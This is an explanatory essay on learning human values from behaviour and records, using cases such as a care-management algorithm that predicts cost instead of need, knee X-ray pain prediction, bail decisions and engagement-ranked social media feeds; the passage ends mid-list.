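# Learning human values from behaviour and artifacts: what measurable proxies miss

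## What it means to learn values from what people do and make

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what people care about from evidence such as what they buy and click on, how they rate things, what they write, and how they arrange a room. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A machine can then pick the actions with the highest numbers. The evidence is always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. For example, a shop can count the packets it sells, but its sales figures don't show whether customers were glad they bought them.

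Writing values down, the obvious alternative to learning them from behaviour, works badly, mostly because there are so many of them and they conflict. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives examples ranging from burgers and fast cars to freedom of speech and the preservation of the tiger, with no obvious common denominator. Even a short list does not settle how much each value should count. A delivery robot should be quick and should not frighten people on the pavement. Few people could say how many seconds of delay it is worth to avoid frightening one pedestrian, though most could watch two robots go by and say which one behaved better. Surveys capture some of this, but they need so much human moderation that they do not scale, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez,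 Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Researchers try to learn people's values from records of what they do. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) surveyed the kinds of behaviour robots can learn from and proposed interpreting each as a choice the person made over alternatives. This interpretation can also apply to shop purchases and editors' decisions.

| Record | Example | What the person could have done instead |
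|---|---|---|
| Choice | Buying a packet of crisps | Buying something else, or nothing |
| Demonstration | Guiding a robot arm through a task | Guiding it along any other path |
| Comparison | Picking the better of two chatbot answers | Picking the other one |
| Correction | Pushing the arm away from a vase | Pushing it less, or elsewhere |
| Off switch | Stopping the robot | Letting it carry on |
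| Expert decision | Accepting a story for a magazine | Rejecting it |
| Text | Telling a robot to keep off the rug | Giving another instruction |
| Physical trace | Shoes lined up by the door | Leaving them where they fell |

Comparisons matter most for chatbots. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions then serve as the score for training the chatbot.

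The right-hand column causes problems because often nobody observes it. Someone who bought crisps because the nuts had run out has not shown a preference for crisps over nuts. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if a learner is wrong about the options, it can get the reward wrong too.

### What counts as a value

Much of the field has tried to learn human values without first settling what a value is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described the values in question, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 90% treated values as measurable.

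The 79% is a rough estimate. The annotators agreed about three times in four on whether a paper defined value at all, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. The sample also leans towards preferences because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four influential works on training language models and other systems, chiefly with human feedback. Still, the practice is common enough that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) to argue against treating preferences as basic.

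De Font-Reaulx offers a workable definition of a value as an outcome paired with how a person would judge it if they encountered it. On this definition, people can value things they have never thought about, let alone chosen.

### From a value to a line of data

Several steps separate a person's values from a row in a database. Thinking and habit turn values, together with beliefs about how the world works, into behaviour, and then a device or clerk records part of that behaviour. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, divide travel decisions in much the same way, into the environment, the traveller's objective, the mechanism of choice and the process of observation. They warn that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences".

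Suppose Anna buys a packet of crisps on the way home and an hour later wishes she hadn't. She likes salt and crunch, but she also cares about her blood pressure. Most of what she values, including her sister and her garden, plays no part in her choice because buying crisps has no bearing on it.

What she buys also depends on her beliefs. She may wrongly think the "oven baked" packet is low in salt, and her purchase would then look exactly like that of someone who knows the salt content and does not mind. In an example from De Font-Reaulx, a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He might like anchovies, or he might like tuna and think the can contains it, and his action fits both explanations equally well.

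People also act out of habit. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015) asked 239 adults how automatic their unhealthy snacking was and how firmly they intended to avoid it, then asked two weeks later what snacks they had eaten, including crisps. Stronger habits went with more snacking (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and firmer intentions with less (−0.17), each with the other held constant, so habit did not cancel out intention. Together with age, sex, weight and education, they accounted for only about 11% of the variation in intake. The study relied on self-reports and added up two weeks of snacks, so it cannot show which snacks people ate out of habit and which they decided to eat, and a shop's sales records cannot show this either.

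Even a closer look at people's behaviour may not show what they want. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, discusses an experiment in which people who often eat popcorn at the cinema went on eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom do so stopped. The regulars' eating looks like habit with no goal behind it, but De Houwer suggests that they may put up with the taste because a film without popcorn feels incomplete to them. The same behaviour could therefore be a habit that reveals nothing they want or a way of getting something they want quite a lot.

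In the last step, recording, the till logs one packet, a price and a time, but not Anna's regret, the half of the packet that went in the bin, or the fact that she looked for nuts first. A smart pantry that reorders whatever runs out would buy her more crisps.

### Unrecorded, mixed up, or hard to say

People often confuse three failures here. The simplest is that nobody recorded what a person felt or wanted. Examples are Anna's regret and the wish not to have a scorpion in the bedroom, which de Font-Reaulx reports having but has never had occasion to show.

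In a different failure, what a person cares about does reach the record, but mixed with habit, error or ignorance. Anna would have more receipts if she weren't concerned about her blood pressure, but nothing in the receipts separates that concern from the habit working against it. Her regret and her concern are both unmeasured components, parts of what people care about that leave no trace, or no separable trace, in the data. They need different remedies. A new kind of record, such as her answer to a question the next morning, would capture the regret. More receipts would not separate the concern from the habit, because a million receipts contain the same mixture as a hundred.

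People also know things they cannot articulate. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave this its usual name, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." One of his examples is that people recognize an acquaintance's face at a glance, yet any description they can give would fit millions of others. Even when the British police of his day had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, the picture was only one clue among others.

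A tacit value is something a person cares about and can often recognise but cannot fully state. An unmeasured value is one that is missing from the record. A value can be tacit even when it is measured. A reader's voting history may thoroughly record her taste in stories, even if no list of criteria she could write would capture it. Anna's regret is unmeasured but not tacit, because she could state it if anyone asked.

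Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 317 million existing human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including editors' acceptances, prizes and readers' votes, and tried to predict them in three ways. The first predictor used only what a computer program can check. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a neural network that learned directly from the texts and judgements, without anyone having to say what made a text good.

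Tested against readers' votes for short stories in a Reddit forum, the written criteria ranked a favoured story above an unfavoured one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network reached 79%, but its accuracy fell towards 73% as the researchers removed cues unrelated to quality. The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the network could predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

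Spangher and colleagues call the remainder a gap rather than tacit knowledge because they inferred it by ruling out other explanations (too few criteria, badly worded criteria, models too weak to apply them). That caution seems right, but what annotators noticed in the texts fits Polanyi's account. They could name what many high-gap texts had in common, such as a twist or a novel idea, but often struggled to describe it further.

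The verdicts are also proxies. Among academic papers, the criteria that predict citations agreed only weakly with those that predict prizes, so a system trained on citations would learn to judge papers by rather different criteria from one trained on prizes.

Any such gap gets more serious once a machine optimises. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Spangher and colleagues found something similar in their models. When they gave more weight to articulated criteria, they lost more of the unarticulated preference, but the reverse did not happen.

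### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, and the machine searches for a policy, a full description of what to do in every situation, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem for an agent that already behaves optimally. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A function that gives zero reward to everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the functions, they used a rule of thumb that favours the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Later researchers have added other ways to choose, and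 there is also a proof that behaviour alone does not determine a person's values if the person may be making mistakes.

Real people do make mistakes, so a learner needs a human model: a set of assumptions about how values, beliefs and errors produce what people do. The most common one makes people noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational). They choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

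$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here *r*(*c*) is the value of option *c*, the sum runs over all the options, and *β* is the rationality parameter. If there are two options, worth 1 and 0, a person with *β* = 1 takes the better one with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%. With *β* = 5 the probability is 99.3%. At *β* = 0 both options are equally likely, and as *β* increases the probability of choosing the worse one approaches zero. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the description that assumes the least about someone who settles, on average, for an option within a certain distance of the best. A larger distance corresponds to a lower *β*.

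A learner uses the same numbers in reverse. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that crisps are worth 1 to Anna and nuts 0, or the other way round. After seeing her take one packet of crisps, it is 73% confident that she values crisps more if it assumes *β* = 1, and 99.3% confident if it assumes *β* = 5. This gap comes entirely from the assumption about her rationality. The learner cannot check that assumption from her choices, because choices between two options determine only *β* multiplied by the difference in value. If she takes crisps 73% of the time, that fits a difference of 1 with *β* = 1 and a difference of 0.2 with *β* = 5 equally well.

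Suppose Anna buys crisps on nine evenings out of ten from habit, although she prefers nuts. Even with *β* = 1, the learner calculates odds of about 3,000 to 1 that she prefers crisps. The formula allows for occasional slips, which become rarer as more is at stake, but not for a habit that consistently favours the option she likes less. The model is therefore misspecified for Anna, meaning that its assumptions exclude the truth, and another month of receipts will only increase the odds it gives to the wrong preference.

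### What was missing, and what would bring it back

Those are the two questions to ask of any system that learns from a record, and the answer to the second may be an extra measurement or an assumption. For Anna, a measurement would be a message the next morning asking whether she was glad of the crisps. An assumption might be that purchases at the same shop and the same hour every day are weaker evidence of what she wants than purchases that break the pattern. Making an assumption takes less effort and bothers nobody, but it cannot be tested with the receipts, and De Houwer's cinema regulars show that a fixed routine can serve a purpose. For taste in stories, collecting more verdicts probably helps more than asking for longer explanations.

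When there is no behaviour to learn from, inferring someone's values depends more on assumptions. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that people's values are coherent. The cousin presumably values being healthy, and a scorpion is bad for that. This reasoning works for nearly everyone but would be unreliable if the cousin kept scorpions.

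## Medical algorithms trained on costs and doctors' grades

Researchers usually can't measure how much a proxy misses, because what it misses isn't in the data. In two medical cases, they could compare the proxy with something closer to what patients and doctors care about. One hospital kept laboratory results as well as bills, and a large arthritis study asked patients about their pain as well as X-raying their knees.

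### Cost in place of need

Health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had rare access to one widely used product, including its inputs, scores and the quantity it predicted.

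The software used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs were age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Predicting cost was a defensible choice because insurers record costs carefully, sicker people generally cost more, and one aim of the programme was to save money.

A bill, however, records only care received. To receive care, a person has to notice that something is wrong, get time off work, reach a clinic and persuade a doctor that it matters. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency visits and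 dialysis, as one would expect if treatment came late.

Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers of transport, jobs, childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but could not say how much each contributed. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

### Testing one score against two outcomes

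The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Its design was simple: take patients with the same score and see whether they were alike in what the score was supposed to predict. If *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

where *E* means the average. The researchers ran the comparison with cost as *Y*, and again with health.

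The software predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close among the highest scores. An audit of costs alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

The algorithm did badly at predicting health. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg) and higher HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months (by 0.6 percentage points), than White patients with the same scores. The laboratory results are stronger evidence than the condition counts, which include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed.

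To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured health only by counting conditions, so 46.5% is a better guide to the scale of the problem than to the right share.

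### Changing the label

In machine learning, the label is what an algorithm learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same patients and kinds of input, changing only the label. They then looked at the patients each predictor placed in roughly the top 3% of a separate test group.

| Label | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Black patients among them |
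|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor did best on its own label, and none did very badly on the others. Someone comparing them on accuracy might have chosen whichever was most convenient. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, and this required no special technique for making algorithms fair.

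The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The 84% figure probably overstates the new label's benefit, because the researchers used illness both to build the label and to measure its success. *RISED* (2026), a framework for auditing medical AI before deployment, requires that an audit's measure of need not be calculated from the training label or the data behind it. The measure must also come from outside the system's own data pipeline, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need. Blood pressure and HbA1c come much closer to meeting these conditions than a count of diagnoses, so repeating the laboratory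 comparison with the new label would be more convincing.

Diagnoses also miss some need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical data suffer from underdiagnosis, because of poor care and because vulnerable people have trouble getting care. Someone who never reaches a clinic has neither a bill nor a diagnosis. Replacing costs with diagnoses removes the distortions that arise between diagnosis and payment, but leaves those that arise earlier. The gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions may therefore be an underestimate.

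A label's quality also depends on its use. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), which discusses insurance, points out that a model can predict spending adequately and still be the wrong tool for judging medical need. An insurer needs to predict spending to set premiums, but a care programme needs to identify the patients who would benefit from a nurse's attention, and neither cost nor illness measures that. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most. The programme may be unable to help some very sick patients, and identifying them would require comparing similar patients inside and outside it.

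*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats the care algorithm as a standard case of label bias, in which the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. It also notes that collecting more data carries its own social and ethical risks, especially in criminal justice and child welfare.

The alternative is to keep the bills and model how need affects cost. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend building a causal model, a diagram of what influences what, in which access to care affects cost separately from need. If the model is right, a learner can treat a low bill as weaker evidence of low need when the patient had trouble getting to a doctor. But if nobody recorded access, researchers have to infer its effect from assumptions or other studies, and Kusner and Loftus warn that many different causal models can produce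 the same data. The hospital already had the laboratory results, so a new measurement was the safer remedy there.

### Knees that hurt more than they should

A doctor's judgement, like a bill, can be a proxy. Radiologists usually describe arthritis of the knee with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 for a healthy-looking joint to 4 for severe damage. It reflects features visible on an X-ray, such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in the 1950s on white British patients.

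The doctor's grade matches knee pain rather poorly. Many people with low grades are in pain, and some with high grades feel little. In the United States, Black patients also report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Researchers had tended to attribute this difference to factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation. That explanation works only if the grade captures everything inside the knee that causes pain.

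Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2021 on X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The score came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as fully straightening the knee, and ran from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more pain. They also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the joint, which made it more likely to use medically meaningful parts of the image. They kept back 1,295 of the patients for testing.

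They then calculated how much more pain Black patients reported than other patients with equally damaged knees, measuring damage first by the grade and then by the network's prediction. Before any adjustment, the gap was 10.6 points. Adjusting for the grade reduced it to 9.7, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1, so the prediction accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The prediction also accounted for about twice as much of the pain gap between richer and poorer patients as the grade did, and nearly four times as much of the gap between patients with and without a college degree.

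So the X-rays contained much of what the grade missed. A network trained to copy radiologists' grades would have missed it too, however many X-rays it was trained on, but patients' own answers made it possible to recover.

The difference could affect who gets surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. Pierson and colleagues simulated choosing candidates who had both severe pain and severe damage, using the network's measure of damage instead of the grade and keeping the number of knees rated severe the same. The share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%. But the researchers could not observe how surgeons decide, and nobody has shown in a trial that the network's measure predicts who benefits from an operation.

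The network was also poor at predicting an individual's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. That is enough to study differences between groups, but it would be weak evidence for telling a particular patient whether her pain comes from her knee.

### Is reported pain the truth?

A pain score is itself a proxy. Two people with the same sensation may choose different numbers, and stress or poor sleep can make the same knee hurt more. *Dispositional traits help explain individual differences in relationships* (Mickle, Staud and colleagues) links patients' personal traits to differences in how X-ray grade relates to pain. Pain is real whether its causes are in the knee or elsewhere, but a surgeon needs to know which, because physical therapy and surgery address causes in the knee, while psychological or social help addresses the others.

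This objection weakens the study less than it might seem to, because the network was given only X-rays. If two groups had identical knees but reported different amounts of pain, and nothing in the images revealed who belonged to which group, the network would have to predict the same pain for both. The difference would then be part of the unexplained 57%.

However, X-rays may reveal a lot about who the patient is. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Knees don't plausibly store this information, so the networks presumably used shortcuts, patterns in the images that happen to go with the answer. According to Healthcare in Europe, a medical news outlet, Hill's team found that an algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.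 *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* adds that the bean predictions came with spurious maps of the image regions that supposedly drove them, so the similar map that Pierson and colleagues published is weak evidence that their network relied on relevant features.

Pierson and colleagues checked whether their network relied on shortcuts. It predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, and they found no sign that it relied on body weight or on the site where a patient had enrolled. In the most informative check, they retrained it without any Black patients. That network could not have learned that Black patients' X-rays go with more pain, yet it accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but racially mixed groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade.

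Pierson and colleagues conclude that a diverse training set helps a network learn what makes knees hurt. It could also help the network learn which patients are Black. The fifth seems fairly secure, but the rest of the 43% is more open to dispute.

### Omitted payoff bias

The grade describes visible damage to a joint, and pain is only one reason to want to know about that damage, so it would be unfair to say that the network beat the radiologists. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) named the general problem omitted payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or at home. With this bias, an algorithm seems to beat an expert because the outcome used to compare them leaves out something the expert cares about.

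Suppose a judge has 200 defendants, split evenly into groups A and B, and room to jail 100. If released, 30 people in group A would miss their court date and one would commit a violent crime. In group B, 20 would miss court and six would commit a violent crime. The judge worries about violence, so she jails group B and releases group A. An algorithm trained only on missed court dates would jail group A and release group B. This would cut missed court dates by a third, from 30 to 20, but raise violent crimes from one to six.

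The algorithm has also allowed five more violent crimes. If the judge considers one violent crime as bad as ten missed court dates, the harm from her decisions is equivalent to 30 + 10 = 40 missed dates, and the harm from the algorithm's is equivalent to 20 + 60 = 80. The algorithm is better only if a violent crime is less bad than two missed dates.

The same kind of comparison may be unfair to the doctors in the care-management programme. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the hospital's data, while choosing the same number of patients by predicted illness would have captured 7.6%. By this measure, the doctors look less than half as good. They also did little to correct the software's racial bias, since 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been picked at random. But the count of conditions doesn't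 show whether the doctors had good or bad reasons for their choices. They may have passed over people who would have refused to take part, or favoured those whom a nurse could help most. Eligibility rules also limited whom they could choose.

One remedy is to measure more of what the expert might care about. Kleinberg and colleagues did this and estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. They estimated that it could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. This addresses the example above, but judges may also have had concerns that nobody recorded, such as whether a defendant would lose a job. Some courts instruct judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. In those courts, a judge's other concerns explain her decisions but don't justify them.

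Another remedy is to model what the expert was trying to do, which researchers also recommend for social media feeds. In a later paper, the economist Ashesh Rambachan asked whether New York City judges' decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions of risk if judges had their own priorities. He had to assume that some facts about a defendant affect a judge's estimate of risk but not those priorities. Under that assumption, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Some of the other judges may also be making mistakes, because their priorities could account for the same decisions.

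## Social media feeds trained on clicks

Social media companies have far more posts than anyone could read, so they rank posts by predicting which ones each user will click, watch or reply to. These predictions are often very good, but people also reply because they are angry and watch videos they later regret. A company can therefore predict its users' behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what they want.

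### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) named this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. The designer of a feed wants to know a mental state, such as whether someone likes a post, but the data contain only behaviour that the mental state helped to cause. The designer therefore has to infer the cause from its effect. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a pulse of sound takes to return, but however many echoes they record, turning those times into distances requires knowing how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity.

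Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods she enjoys. However, she can't resist Doritos, and has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show that she eats whatever Doritos are there, so it keeps ordering large bags. Greed doesn't cause this failure, because the manufacturer in the example wants only to please her, so that she will buy another pantry or recommend it to her friends.

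As with Anna's receipts, another year of records would not show whether the pantry's owner is glad to have the Doritos. Extra data could make things worse, since the pantry's orders influence what she eats. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the same loop in social media, where a ranking changes what people see and their reactions become training data for the next ranking. Lerman adds that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so training for accuracy favours them.

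### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the problem into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and the model counts system 2's preferences as the person's own. Four numbers describe the feed and its user:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
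- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item grabs system 1, in which case the person moves to the next item without deciding to.

A session has two stages. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v̄* − *W*. In the second, system 2 has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to grab system 1. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, each costing *W*. For someone who chooses to visit, the averages are therefore

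$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose *v̄* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. The person wants five items, with a total net value of 10. The table shows the effect of the company making its feed more "moreish", the paper's term for a higher *p*. An automatic run here includes the item that starts it.

| *p* | Items in an automatic run | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value of session | Net value per item |
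|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 0 (stays away) | 0 | – |

Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when *p* is about 0.91, the point where they become worthless to the user. Beyond that point, system 2 expects a loss and decides against visiting. The company would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly deleted the app.

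The model also shows why more records of the same kind don't help. If two of the numbers are swapped, so that *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, every session length is exactly as likely as before, because the length depends on the two stages together and not on which is which. Sessions therefore still average 14 items, but the average session is now worth 16 instead of 1. A company that recorded only session lengths could never tell these feeds apart, however many users it had.

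Moreish content, which leaves people wanting more, isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a company to a party host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest, which is a mistake with crisps but fine with salad. Funnier videos may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable, so engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the most engagement can differ from the content with the most value in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of tutorials where one short video would do. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value.

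A company could find out which situation it is in by changing the design. It might add suggested breaks to the feed. People who still want more will carry on, while those watching automatically get a chance to stop, so many people leaving after each break suggests that the content is moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are another warning sign.

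The last of these signs depends on the model's assumption that users correctly foresee how much time they will waste. Someone who underestimates it would keep visiting even though the visits left them worse off, and the company would get no warning.

Clicks can also mislead when nobody is impulsive, because they record that someone chose an item, not how much they liked it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a population in which most users mildly like popular items and a few love niche ones. If those few are rare enough, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. In one calculation, mixing in niche items and dropping them for users who showed no interest reduced engagement by 0.12% and increased the value to users by 53.4%. These figures come from a model, but they suggest that some improvements for users may reduce engagement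 only slightly.

### Friends' posts on Facebook

Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether a ranking trained on snap decisions is more prejudiced too. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list where each film was recommended by a named stranger. The researchers used names that suggested different races and genders, and assigned them at random. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds.

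With plenty of time, people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to be from their own group, compared with 3.1 points when they were in a hurry. An algorithm trained on the unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place above the others, while one trained on the hurried choices ranked them 2.7 places above. The evidence that people's own choices showed favouritism is not very robust, though. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, participants showed no significant favouritism in either condition, but the algorithms again favoured own-group recommendations, more strongly when trained on hurried choices.

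The researchers then audited Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts. Over Zoom, 662 American users shared their screens and rated their friends' posts among the first 60 items, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. An interviewer noted each friend's apparent race. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.21). Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked above other-race posts in the next quarter up. Yet users said they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally. In a study of 200 users in India that compared Hindus with Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

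If automatic behaviour causes this gap, it should shrink where people choose more carefully. In a separate survey, users reported thinking harder about adding a Facebook friend than about reacting to a post. Among 436 of the American users, Agan and colleagues found no detectable favouritism in Facebook's friend suggestions (People You May Know), and could rule out a gap of more than about 0.19 places. The Indian estimate was also small, but too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.8.

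This comparison is suggestive, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways. The ratings also differed, because users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them and suggested friends by how familiar they were. This difference matters for the objection that users may have hidden a real preference for their own race. The researchers answer that none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed that the study was about race, which is fairly convincing. They also argue that dishonest answers should have distorted both comparisons, but this is weaker because people have little reason to lie about whether someone looks familiar.

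### Political posts on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

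Twitter's internal experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But overall, users said they wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those tweets were much angrier than the political tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.75 standard deviations) and left users feeling worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations).

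The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit compared feeds at only one point in time. If users had already learned to post what the ranking promotes, the chronological feed would also contain more of those posts, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers a later study of X, in which researchers again found a mismatch between the feed and users' values. They traced it to differences between types of engagement.

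### Comparing quick behaviour with slow

Those differences offer one way to recover what people want. Lingering on a post takes no thought, but commenting usually does. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating lingering as weak evidence that people like a certain kind of post if they seldom do anything more deliberate with it.

Giving more weight to slower behaviour reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose users favour friends from their own group by 6 percentage points in what they linger on, 4 in what they like and 2 in what they comment on, and a survey scores these behaviours 3, 2 and 1 for how automatic they are. Extending this trend to a score of zero suggests that fully deliberate users would show no favouritism. But the trend might flatten, in which case some of the favouritism is deliberate. The data can't be used to tell which is true, because no recorded behaviour has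 a score of zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that designers need a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour, which psychologists have mostly not produced. Psychologists can usually say that haste increases prejudice, but not by how much. A simpler difficulty is that slow behaviour isn't always favourable, since some people take great care over an angry reply.

Partial corrections can still be useful. Search engines used to treat a click as a sign of a good result, until eye-tracking studies helped show that people click on whatever is near the top. Correcting for this improved the rankings, even though nobody had a complete theory of why people click.

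### Asking a small sample

A company can also ask people what they want. It can't ask everyone about everything, but Agan and colleagues show how a small survey could correct a large log:

1. Collect both ratings and clicks from a sample of users.
2. Train a model to predict the difference between the two from the characteristics of the user and the post.
3. Add the predicted difference to everyone's ranking.

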